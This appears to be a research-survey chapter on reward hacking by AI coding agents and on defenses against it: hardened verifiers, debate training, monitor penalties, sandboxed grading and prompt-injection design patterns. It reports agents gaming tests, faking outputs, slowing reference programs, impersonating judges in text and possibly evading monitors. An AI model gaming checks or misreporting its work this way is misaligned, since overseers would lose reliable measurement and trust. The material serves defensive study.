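### How many tasks can an agent cheat on?

The Qwen monitor learns about a shortcut only after the policy has started using it. Hardening is an attempt to find and close shortcuts beforehand. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, began by auditing 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task's verifier without doing the work, and did not show them the verifier's code. An LLM judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks, which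 covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total.

In one task, the agent must set up a virtual display so that a standard command reports three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process disguised as the display server, or replacing the command with a script that printed the three resolutions. A patch against one of these tricks leaves the other two available.

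The audit measures how many tasks an agent can cheat on when told to, not how often agents cheat on their own. The exact number of hackable tasks is also uncertain. An October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, based on the same number of hacks (3,632). Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so the difference comes from the other four benchmarks. Those overlap, and the papers may have handled duplicates differently.

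### Hacker, fixer and solver

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the patch takes effect only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

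For `parse_date`, the hacker might submit a table of the tested strings. The fixer could then add randomly generated dates to the tests, and the solver would check that an honest parser still passes.

The aim is for a cheap model to protect a verifier against stronger models, including future ones. To make up for its weakness, the hacker can read the verifier's source code, which an agent in training or evaluation normally can't. Without the source, the hacker would have to guess what the verifier checks, and the fixer can only patch what the hacker finds.

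KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, shows how much seeing the verifier's source code helps a hacker. The verifier divides the running time of a reference program by the running time of the agent's program. One hacker that had read this formula realised it could slow down the reference instead of speeding up its own program. It found the reference in memory, made the reference do useless calculations before each timing, and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with the source used this trick twice, while agents without it never did in 49 attempts.

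Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the hardened verifiers with attacks from stronger models that couldn't read the source. Some of these attackers received descriptions of published exploits.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Published exploits as hints? | Attacks that succeed before | Attacks that succeed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 76% | 0% |
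| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 50% | 39% |

The results are uneven partly because all 100 KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a patch for one task protects the rest. The final verifier for matrix multiplication, the task used for testing, contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. But the 77 Terminal Bench tasks share only some standard code, and a few of them can't be repaired at all. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks the same as an ordinary deletion inside the test container.

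The zeros for KernelBench cover only old attacks. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the verifier, so the attackers never had a chance to respond to the hardened version.

### Patches that reject honest work

On KernelBench, the loop ended with a verifier that stopped every attack by rejecting everything. To save computation, the researchers used a fixed reference solution in place of a solver agent. The reference never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that function. But the task instructions recommend the function, and the final verifier rejected every honest solution from both test models.

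Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax the two defences responsible. The verifier again accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, about the same rates as before hardening, and the attacks still failed. The zeros in the table come from this relaxed version.

On Terminal Bench, a language model did act as the solver, but honest success still fell from 76% to 65%. For a task about debugging a logistic regression program, the fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The tests caught agents that faked the signal that the calculation had finished, but they also rejected honest repairs that added regularisation, a common technique that changes the gradients. In training, such losses can make a trick earn more reward than correct work, as in the today's-date example.

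Zeng and colleagues check patches more strictly. A reviewer rejects any patch that weakens real checks or changes what the task requires. Every honest solution collected so far must still pass, and a new solver must solve the task from the instructions alone. They also move the verifier into a separate sandbox before the loop begins. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked the hardened tasks without hints. The table gives success rates per attempt.

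| Attacker | Cannot read source: before | Cannot read source: after | Can read source: before | Can read source: after | Honest success: before | Honest success: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% |

Honest solutions fared much better than in the earlier study. Without any checks on patches, Claude Opus 5's honest success would have dropped to 71.2%. The checks worked less well on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

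Letting the hacker read the source mattered here too. When verifiers were hardened against a hacker that couldn't read it, Claude Opus 5 later broke them in 25.8% of attempts without the source and 91.2% with it.

Attackers that could read the source still succeeded about half the time after hardening. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts with the source and in none without it. A policy in training usually can't read the source, but it receives verdicts on thousands of attempts and may gradually learn from them much of what it would learn from reading the source.

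Repeated rounds helped because patches created new targets. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests borrowed from another library. The fixer wrote its own, and the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then built the comparisons directly into the tests. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected successful attacks on the original verifier and repaired it once. That repair still relied on the borrowed function. Claude Opus 5 broke it in all three attempts with access to the source, but failed in all three against the verifier from the repeated rounds.

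The gains shrink as the loop continues. Without the source, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 30% to 13% in the first five rounds, then only to 12% over the next ten. With the source, it was still falling in those later rounds, from 73% to 63%. All of these attackers were told to cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave training a policy against the hardened verifiers to future work, so the effect on learned hacking is unknown.

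### Training the critic as well

Patching changes the verifier's code. A team can also train the verifier alongside the generator, as a GAN does. (Retraining a judge once, as Zhao and colleagues did against empty openers, only produces another fixed verifier.)

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt at this with language models, using grade-school mathematics. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that did so. The verifier then trained on new solutions from both, and the cycle repeated. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

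Known answers determined which solutions were correct, so any mistake that the provers and the verifier came to share would conflict with those answers. But this also limits the method to tasks where the answers are already known.

*RLAC* needs less checking because its validator tests only the one fault that the critic proposes. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the critic picked a claim that was probably false. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, then checked that claim against Wikipedia. Training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every claim reached 87% with 5.7 times as many calls to the fact-checker, and training with a learned reward model reached 72%.

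The validator prevents the critic from earning reward for reporting faults that don't exist, but it can't correct for real faults that the critic never reports. In theory, the critic always picks the requirement that the output is most likely to violate. In practice, the critic has to propose a fault before training can reinforce looking for it, much as a policy has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. If the critic for `parse_date` never checks century years, the generator earns full reward even if its code gets them wrong.

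The generator can also still exploit the validator's mistakes. The biography experiment used FactScore for both the reward and the final score, so the results wouldn't show whether the policy had learned to exploit FactScore's errors.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and trained without any external check. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an LLM judge provides the reward. They used a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. They trained the policy on competition-style mathematics problems and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

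In the baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In a debate, a second player, Bob, criticises the solution before the judge decides. The same model plays Alice and Bob with different prompts. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes she receives, r, and Bob's is 1 − r.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that policy. Avoiding the later collapse is more useful than the higher peak, because a team without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

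In the baseline, Alice also began adding comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. With a weakened judge, one comment read "The judge is convinced". Nobody had planted this behaviour, and it comes closer to learned prompt injection than the nested template code in *Gaia2* does, although a fake verdict isn't quite an instruction. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. The late solutions in the debate runs didn't show these habits.

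However, debate created its own exploit. Without a length limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, though 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. They think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Wells and colleagues report a similar experiment with a Qwen model, in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

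The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to bluff by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as in an ordinary debate with the normal judge. But she also learned to argue in bold text and capital letters. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge.

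Debate also depends on training Bob, the critic. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline. Training both players has drawbacks, however. Half of each batch goes to training Bob, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak.

### What if generator and critic drift together?

Chu and colleagues' CycleGAN networks shared an objective and exchanged a hidden code. Debate removes most of the incentive for such cooperation because Alice's and Bob's shares of the votes always add up to 1, so they can't both gain from a signal that the judge doesn't understand.

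Even with a fixed total score, Alice and Bob could both become better at rhetoric and worse at mathematics while each still won about half the time. Kenton and colleagues looked for instability by pairing each version of one player with slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. Because this test compares the players only with each other, it would not detect both steadily becoming less accurate. The accuracy measurements did rule that out, but they required knowing the correct answers.

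During training, the only link to the truth was the judge's ability to recognise sound mathematics, and the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. A persuasive falsehood may be much harder to detect in a field where the judge can't work out the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a way to label answers, without training the debaters. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, debate helped only if the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. The paper also cites research in which several forms of oversight, including debate, all worked less well as the overseen model grew stronger.

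The debate experiment supports a weaker version of the Qwen Team's claim. The judge never changed, but it stayed useful for longer because an opponent trained alongside the generator pointed out the generator's errors.

### Penalising hacks during training

A team can also leave a flawed verifier in place and deal with suspected hacks as they occur. Researchers compared several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The verifier called a function named `run_tests()`, and a solution could replace the real tests by defining its own version of that function. Nobody told the model about this loophole, and it attempted the hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training. In every training run, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards it hacked 79% of the time.

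With 256 answers per step, 0.09% is about 0.2 attempts per step, roughly an eighth of the lowest rate at which an exploit took off in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Their threshold therefore doesn't carry over to other training set-ups.

The researchers tried penalizing answers that a monitor flagged as hacks, and they tried screening, which excludes flagged answers from the training update. As monitors, they used the full set of correct tests, versions of that test-based monitor with deliberate errors, an LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5), and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable and drops that instruction afterwards. This aims to make the model associate hacking with the instruction. They ran each method three times.

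| Method | Hacking after training | Effect on coding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact monitor, penalty | About 0% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Exact monitor, screening | 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average, with one failed run | More harm than screening at the same accuracy |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | Less harm than with the LLM judge |
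| Probe, screening | One failed run | Less harm than with the LLM judge |
| LLM judge, penalty | Some protection | Substantial loss |
| LLM judge, screening | Two failed runs | Substantial loss |
| Inoculation prompting | Partial protection, very uneven | Largest loss with the most protective prompt |

Accuracy alone doesn't explain these results. The probe was right only 80% of the time during training, yet its penalty worked better than that of the 90% accurate monitor. The LLM judge was right about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. It also raised many false alarms, so honest solutions were penalized too.

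A penalty can fail even if the monitor catches most hacks. In these experiments, an answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing. If the monitor catches a share d of the hacks and subtracts a penalty P each time, a hack earns on average

$$0.5 + 3 - dP$$

A wrong answer earns 0.5, and a hack earns more than that on average unless the penalty P is greater than 3/d, where d is the monitor's detection rate. The researchers set P to 3. At d = 0.9, a hack earned 0.8 on average, so training continued to reinforce hacking. A penalty of 4 would lower this average to −0.1, but a correct solution that the monitor flagged by mistake would then earn −0.5, less than a wrong answer.

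Screening also failed in one run with the LLM judge, where the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The judge began to flag nearly everything, so almost all of the answers left for the update were the few hacks it had missed. The model may have learned to evade the monitor, though there were too few runs to be sure. In the runs where hacking took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training.

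## How can a code pipeline keep the generator from steering the reviewer?

The design of a pipeline can remove some opportunities to cheat in advance, while monitors and penalties deal with a coding agent that has already tried. As long as the coding agent in the date-parser pipeline can write to every file in the project, it can influence both the test results and the reviewing agent's verdict without improving the function.

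### Write permissions

A first step is to let the coding agent write only to its own source files, while a separate account owns the tests, the review criteria and the record of verdicts. *sudo L7* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, takes each grade from the grader's output rather than from a file the agent could modify. It also checks the grading program against its official release.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted themselves. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which read-only access prevents. Read-only access doesn't prevent a solution from recognising a tested input or returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and OpenAI's models used such methods more often.

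Making tests read-only barely hinders the coding agent, because it can still run them. Some tasks require new tests, which someone other than the coding agent has to approve.

The operating system should enforce these permissions, because an agent can ignore a prompt. The freeCodeCamp tutorial describes a framework called Superpowers, in which agents frequently skip reviews to save tokens because only their instructions require the reviews. In Claude Forge, the reviewer can write only to the feedback file and the generator can't approve its own work. But the orchestrator that moves work to the next stage is itself a Claude Code session, so the rule still depends partly on a model. An ordinary program that merges a change only after finding a valid approval would remove that dependence. Review loops can triple token use and stretch a ten-minute feature to 30 to 45 minutes.

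### Running the tests outside the coding agent's sandbox

Genuine tests can produce false results if the submitted code controls the machine they run on. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench patch that adds a configuration file. The test runner loads this file automatically, and the file overwrites the outcome of each test. In another attack, an agent replaced a download utility that the test set-up later used, and the replacement installed a test runner that always reported success.

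The team can copy the finished source files into a fresh container and test them there. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) recommends this separation in a checklist for benchmark builders. *sudo L7* also stops any processes the agent left running, and its grader ignores instruction files in the workspace. A fresh container excludes the agent's changes to its own sandbox, but the submitted code still has to run there, and any malicious configuration file in the patch is copied in with it.

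SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues' framework, separates running the code from judging the result. For `parse_date`, a trusted program outside the container would send in "29/02/1900", receive whatever the function returns, and compare it with the expected error. The expected answers never enter the container, so even code that takes over the whole container can only send back answers it has worked out or guessed. Each test or group of related tests gets a fresh container. In one Terminal-Bench task that lacked this protection, the Python half of a program could replace the compiled C half before that half was tested.

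Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing benchmark tasks to SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 each, and its verdicts agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then had agents attack the converted tasks with access to the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. None of the others got through because of a flaw in the framework, and most exploited weak tests carried over from the original tasks. (On 429 known attacks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench none. That comparison favours SplitBench, because each conversion had to reject those attacks.)

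This design depends on the container and the trusted program. In one conversion, the trusted program used a number in the submission's output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. Containers also share the core of the host's operating system, and virtual machines would provide stronger isolation. Network access is another risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network controls through a package server they were allowed to use. `parse_date` doesn't need the network during testing, so the team can turn off network access.

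### Tests the coding agent never sees

A function that looks up the visible test strings in a table passes no matter how well the team protects the tests, but held-out tests catch it. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the agents' honest performance, so the team should keep the visible suite and add a hidden one.

Hidden tests lose value with use, because every verdict gives the coding agent some information about them. The team should run them rarely, return as little detail as possible and replace them regularly.

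Random test inputs are easy to generate, but most don't separate right programs from wrong ones. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The agent earns 1 for such an input, 0 if the outputs match and −1 if the input is invalid, so nobody has to supply the right answer. They then chose among 64 programs per problem by comparing the programs' outputs on these inputs. On USA Computing Olympiad problems, choosing at random gave a correct program 63% of the time, choosing with random inputs 70%, and choosing with the agent's inputs 74.5%.

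In one of their examples, two programs passed all of a benchmark's tests but returned 159 and 167 on a list of seven numbers that the agent found. The second program had ignored a rule about which numbers it could remove. The team could compare `parse_date` with an established date library, and a search for disagreements might then find 29 February 1900 even if nobody had thought of century years. A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong but not which one, and the search can't detect a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

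### What should the reviewer read?

The test results are now much harder to fake, but the reviewing agent still reads whatever the coding agent wrote. A program can remove the comments, commit message and description before the review. In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, this made reviewers once again reject every change they had initially rejected. Some text has to stay, because error messages are part of what the program does and a reviewer would struggle to follow code in which every variable had a meaningless name.

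A reviewer that can't see comments also loses useful information. Suppose `parse_date` refuses two-digit years because another system misreads them. Without the comment that explains this, the refusal looks like a missing feature, and the reviewer may reject correct code. The reviewer also can't notice a false comment that would mislead later developers. Reasons like the one for `parse_date` can go into the specification, which the coding agent can't edit, but a person has to write them.

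The team could instead have another model paraphrase the text. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that paraphrasing documents reduced the success of hidden injections more than a commercial-style safety filter did, across three families of frontier models. But the benefit varied a lot, and a defence that halved successful attacks on Claude Haiku might do nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests didn't include code, and an accurate paraphrase would repeat any false claims in the text.

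Reviewing each change twice avoids some of these losses. The first reviewer sees the code, the specification and the test results. The second also sees the comments and description and can add objections, but can't overturn the first reviewer's rejection. If the merge program enforces this rule, no description can turn that rejection into an approval. This requires an extra review, and some honest changes will fail because the first reviewer can't see the explanation they needed.

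### Verdicts that a program can check

A reviewer's free-form report can carry injected text to the next agent. The team can require a fixed set of fields: a verdict, a type of fault from a list, an input that triggers the fault, and the sentence in the specification that the result violates. An ordinary program checks the format and counts a malformed report as a rejection. By contrast, the software in Wahi's loop filled in a 3 for every missing rating.

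The program then runs the input. If the reviewer claims that `parse_date` turns "31/02/2026" into 3 March, the program can confirm it, and the coding agent's explanations can't change the result. Running the input also exposes unfounded objections, which protects correct code.

Approvals can't be proven the same way, because no finite list of successful inputs shows that a function is correct. The team can require the reviewer to submit the inputs it tried and have the program record the results. That exposes a reviewer that approved without testing anything, but a manipulated reviewer can still choose easy inputs. Some problems, such as confusing structure, have no failing input and need a person's judgement.

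### When the checks disagree

A person should look at a change if the tests pass but the reviewer objects without supplying a failing input, or if the two reviewers reach different verdicts. The coding agent should also be able to report that a task is impossible. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the self-contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Honest performance fell only slightly.

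Human reviewers can be misled too. In the same study, LLM monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a change that contradicted the task because the agent said it preserved "backward compatibility", and a busy engineer might do the same. Showing reviewers the execution results before the coding agent's explanation would help, as would sending them few enough cases to read each one properly. Mistakes that all the checks share still won't show up as disagreements.

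### Designs that confine untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for keeping a system secure even if an attacker can mislead its language model. They are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
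|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the pick, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
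| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles the results without seeing them | Falsify the results |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before later steps | Influence the steps before the deletion |

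The dual LLM pattern could protect the coding agent when it looks up date formats on the web. A model without tools would turn each page into a strict list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters, and the coding agent would see only that list. An outsider's comment would then be unlikely to reach the reviewer, but the coding agent would lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

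CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses the code-then-execute pattern. One model turns the user's request into a program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, to process any untrusted text. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and checks these labels before every tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks with planted injections. CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded.

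*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) later reran CaMeL with a different model and got less favourable results. With the label checks switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded. Separating the two models wasn't enough on its own, because when a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the agent sometimes wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

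Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, with a 7-billion-parameter agent. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack the researchers wrote specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The test was small, was run by a security company and has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers acknowledge that their attack may have been weak.

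### A confined reviewer can still be wrong

These designs control which actions untrusted text can trigger. A code review is harder to protect because the untrusted code is supposed to determine the outcome. If the team gives the reviewer no tools, shows it one change at a time and accepts only the words "approve" and "reject", an injected comment can't make the reviewer delete a file or approve a different change. But it can still turn "reject" into "approve", which is enough for the coding agent to get its change accepted.

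Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit for an assistant that screens job applications. If a separate model scores each résumé, no applicant can lower anyone else's score, but an applicant can still trick the model into overstating their years of experience. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text. They regard tasks in which untrusted content must drive an important action as the deepest open problem in the area.

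Some of the pipeline's protections don't depend on any model's judgment. If the permissions, containers and merge program work as intended, the coding agent can't edit the tests or the verdict, its code can't overwrite a test result, and its description can't reverse a rejection based on the code alone.

The rest depends on the reviewer's resistance and skill. The reviewer has to ignore a command inside an error message, doubt a misleading function name and notice that 1900 wasn't a leap year. Repeated attempts can also make an injection more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Capping revision rounds therefore reduces the risk, but it also stops some honest agents before they have fixed their code.

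### Testing the pipeline with known-bad changes

The team can test these measures by submitting changes it knows are wrong. Good sources are the coding agent's failures on the ground truth check, reversed bug fixes, and deliberate attacks. These changes should go through the same pipeline as ordinary ones, with the same number of revisions allowed but the final merge disabled. The team should also submit correct changes to check that the pipeline accepts them, because a pipeline that rejects everything has a false positive rate (FPR) of zero.

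Suppose the team gets these results for `parse_date`:

| Kind of fault | Submitted | Accepted | Estimated FPR | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and month swapped | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Wrong leap years in century years | 50 | 12 | 24% | 36% |
| Returns today's date for unreadable input | 50 | 4 | 8% | 17% |
| Any fault, plus a comment claiming prior approval | 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |

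A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the pipeline accepts a share f of such changes, the chance that it accepts none of n independent ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of f that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 20 changes, this gives 14%. A pipeline that accepts one in eight changes with the false comment would still reject all 20 in about 7% of such tests. In the earlier example, a team whose agent succeeds 1% of the time needed an FPR of about 0.12% for 89% of its accepted functions to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the team would have to see about 2,500 bad changes rejected in a row.

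The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent, but 20 rewordings of one comment may provide little more information than one. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which evaluates small coding agents, follows the advice to account for such clusters and calculate the necessary sample size beforehand. It also measures how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. A reviewing agent's verdicts can vary in the same way, so the team should submit each change several times.

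The overall FPR depends on which mistakes the coding agent makes. If 70% of its wrong functions swap day and month, 20% mishandle century years and 10% return today's date, the estimates in the table give an overall FPR of 5.6%. If a new version of the agent swaps day and month less often, so that the shares become 20%, 30% and 50%, the overall FPR doubles to 11.2% even though the pipeline hasn't changed. The team therefore needs to repeat the measurement whenever it changes or retrains the coding agent, and to include any new kinds of fault.

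### Reward hacking as a problem of institutional design

One AI researcher argued in August 2026 that teams should treat reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. Like the Qwen Team, the researcher expects a powerful enough policy to exploit any fixed reward, and also expects people who patch loopholes by hand to fall behind eventually. The researcher instead proposes something like a legal system, with rights of appeal, separate lower and higher judges, a growing archive of past hacks, and random audits.

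An agent that considers a task impossible would submit an appeal with checkable evidence, such as a missing file, and state the probability that the judge will uphold it. Training would penalise the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Exaggerating would therefore raise the agent's average penalty. If it expects to win 20% of the time, the average is 0.16 if it says 20% and 0.65 if it says 90%. A separate penalty would apply to agents that keep quiet about impossible tasks, since they could otherwise avoid the first penalty by never appealing.

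The experiment with *ImpossibleBench* supports the right of appeal, at least for OpenAI's models, and SplitBench supports the separation of powers. Nobody appears to have tested the whole system. An appeal also gives a judge more of the generator's text to read, so the generator could use it as another way to steer the verdict. The proposal addresses this by requiring evidence that a program can check and having one judge decide before seeing the appeal.

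The comparison with courts is weaker for the judges, because a higher court consists of different people, while a second language model may share the first one's errors. A stated limitation of the proposal is that the highest automated judge can be wrong and that training can exploit a blind spot common to the whole system. Scoring the agents' stated probabilities doesn't solve this, because it rewards them for predicting the judge's ruling even when the ruling is wrong.

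Random audits by people are the main safeguard against shared blind spots, but they require a lot of work. Suppose the date-parser team approves 500 changes a month, 25 of them wrong, and audits ten at random. Even if the auditors never make a mistake, they have a 60% chance of finding none of the wrong changes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to audit nearly 60 changes a month.
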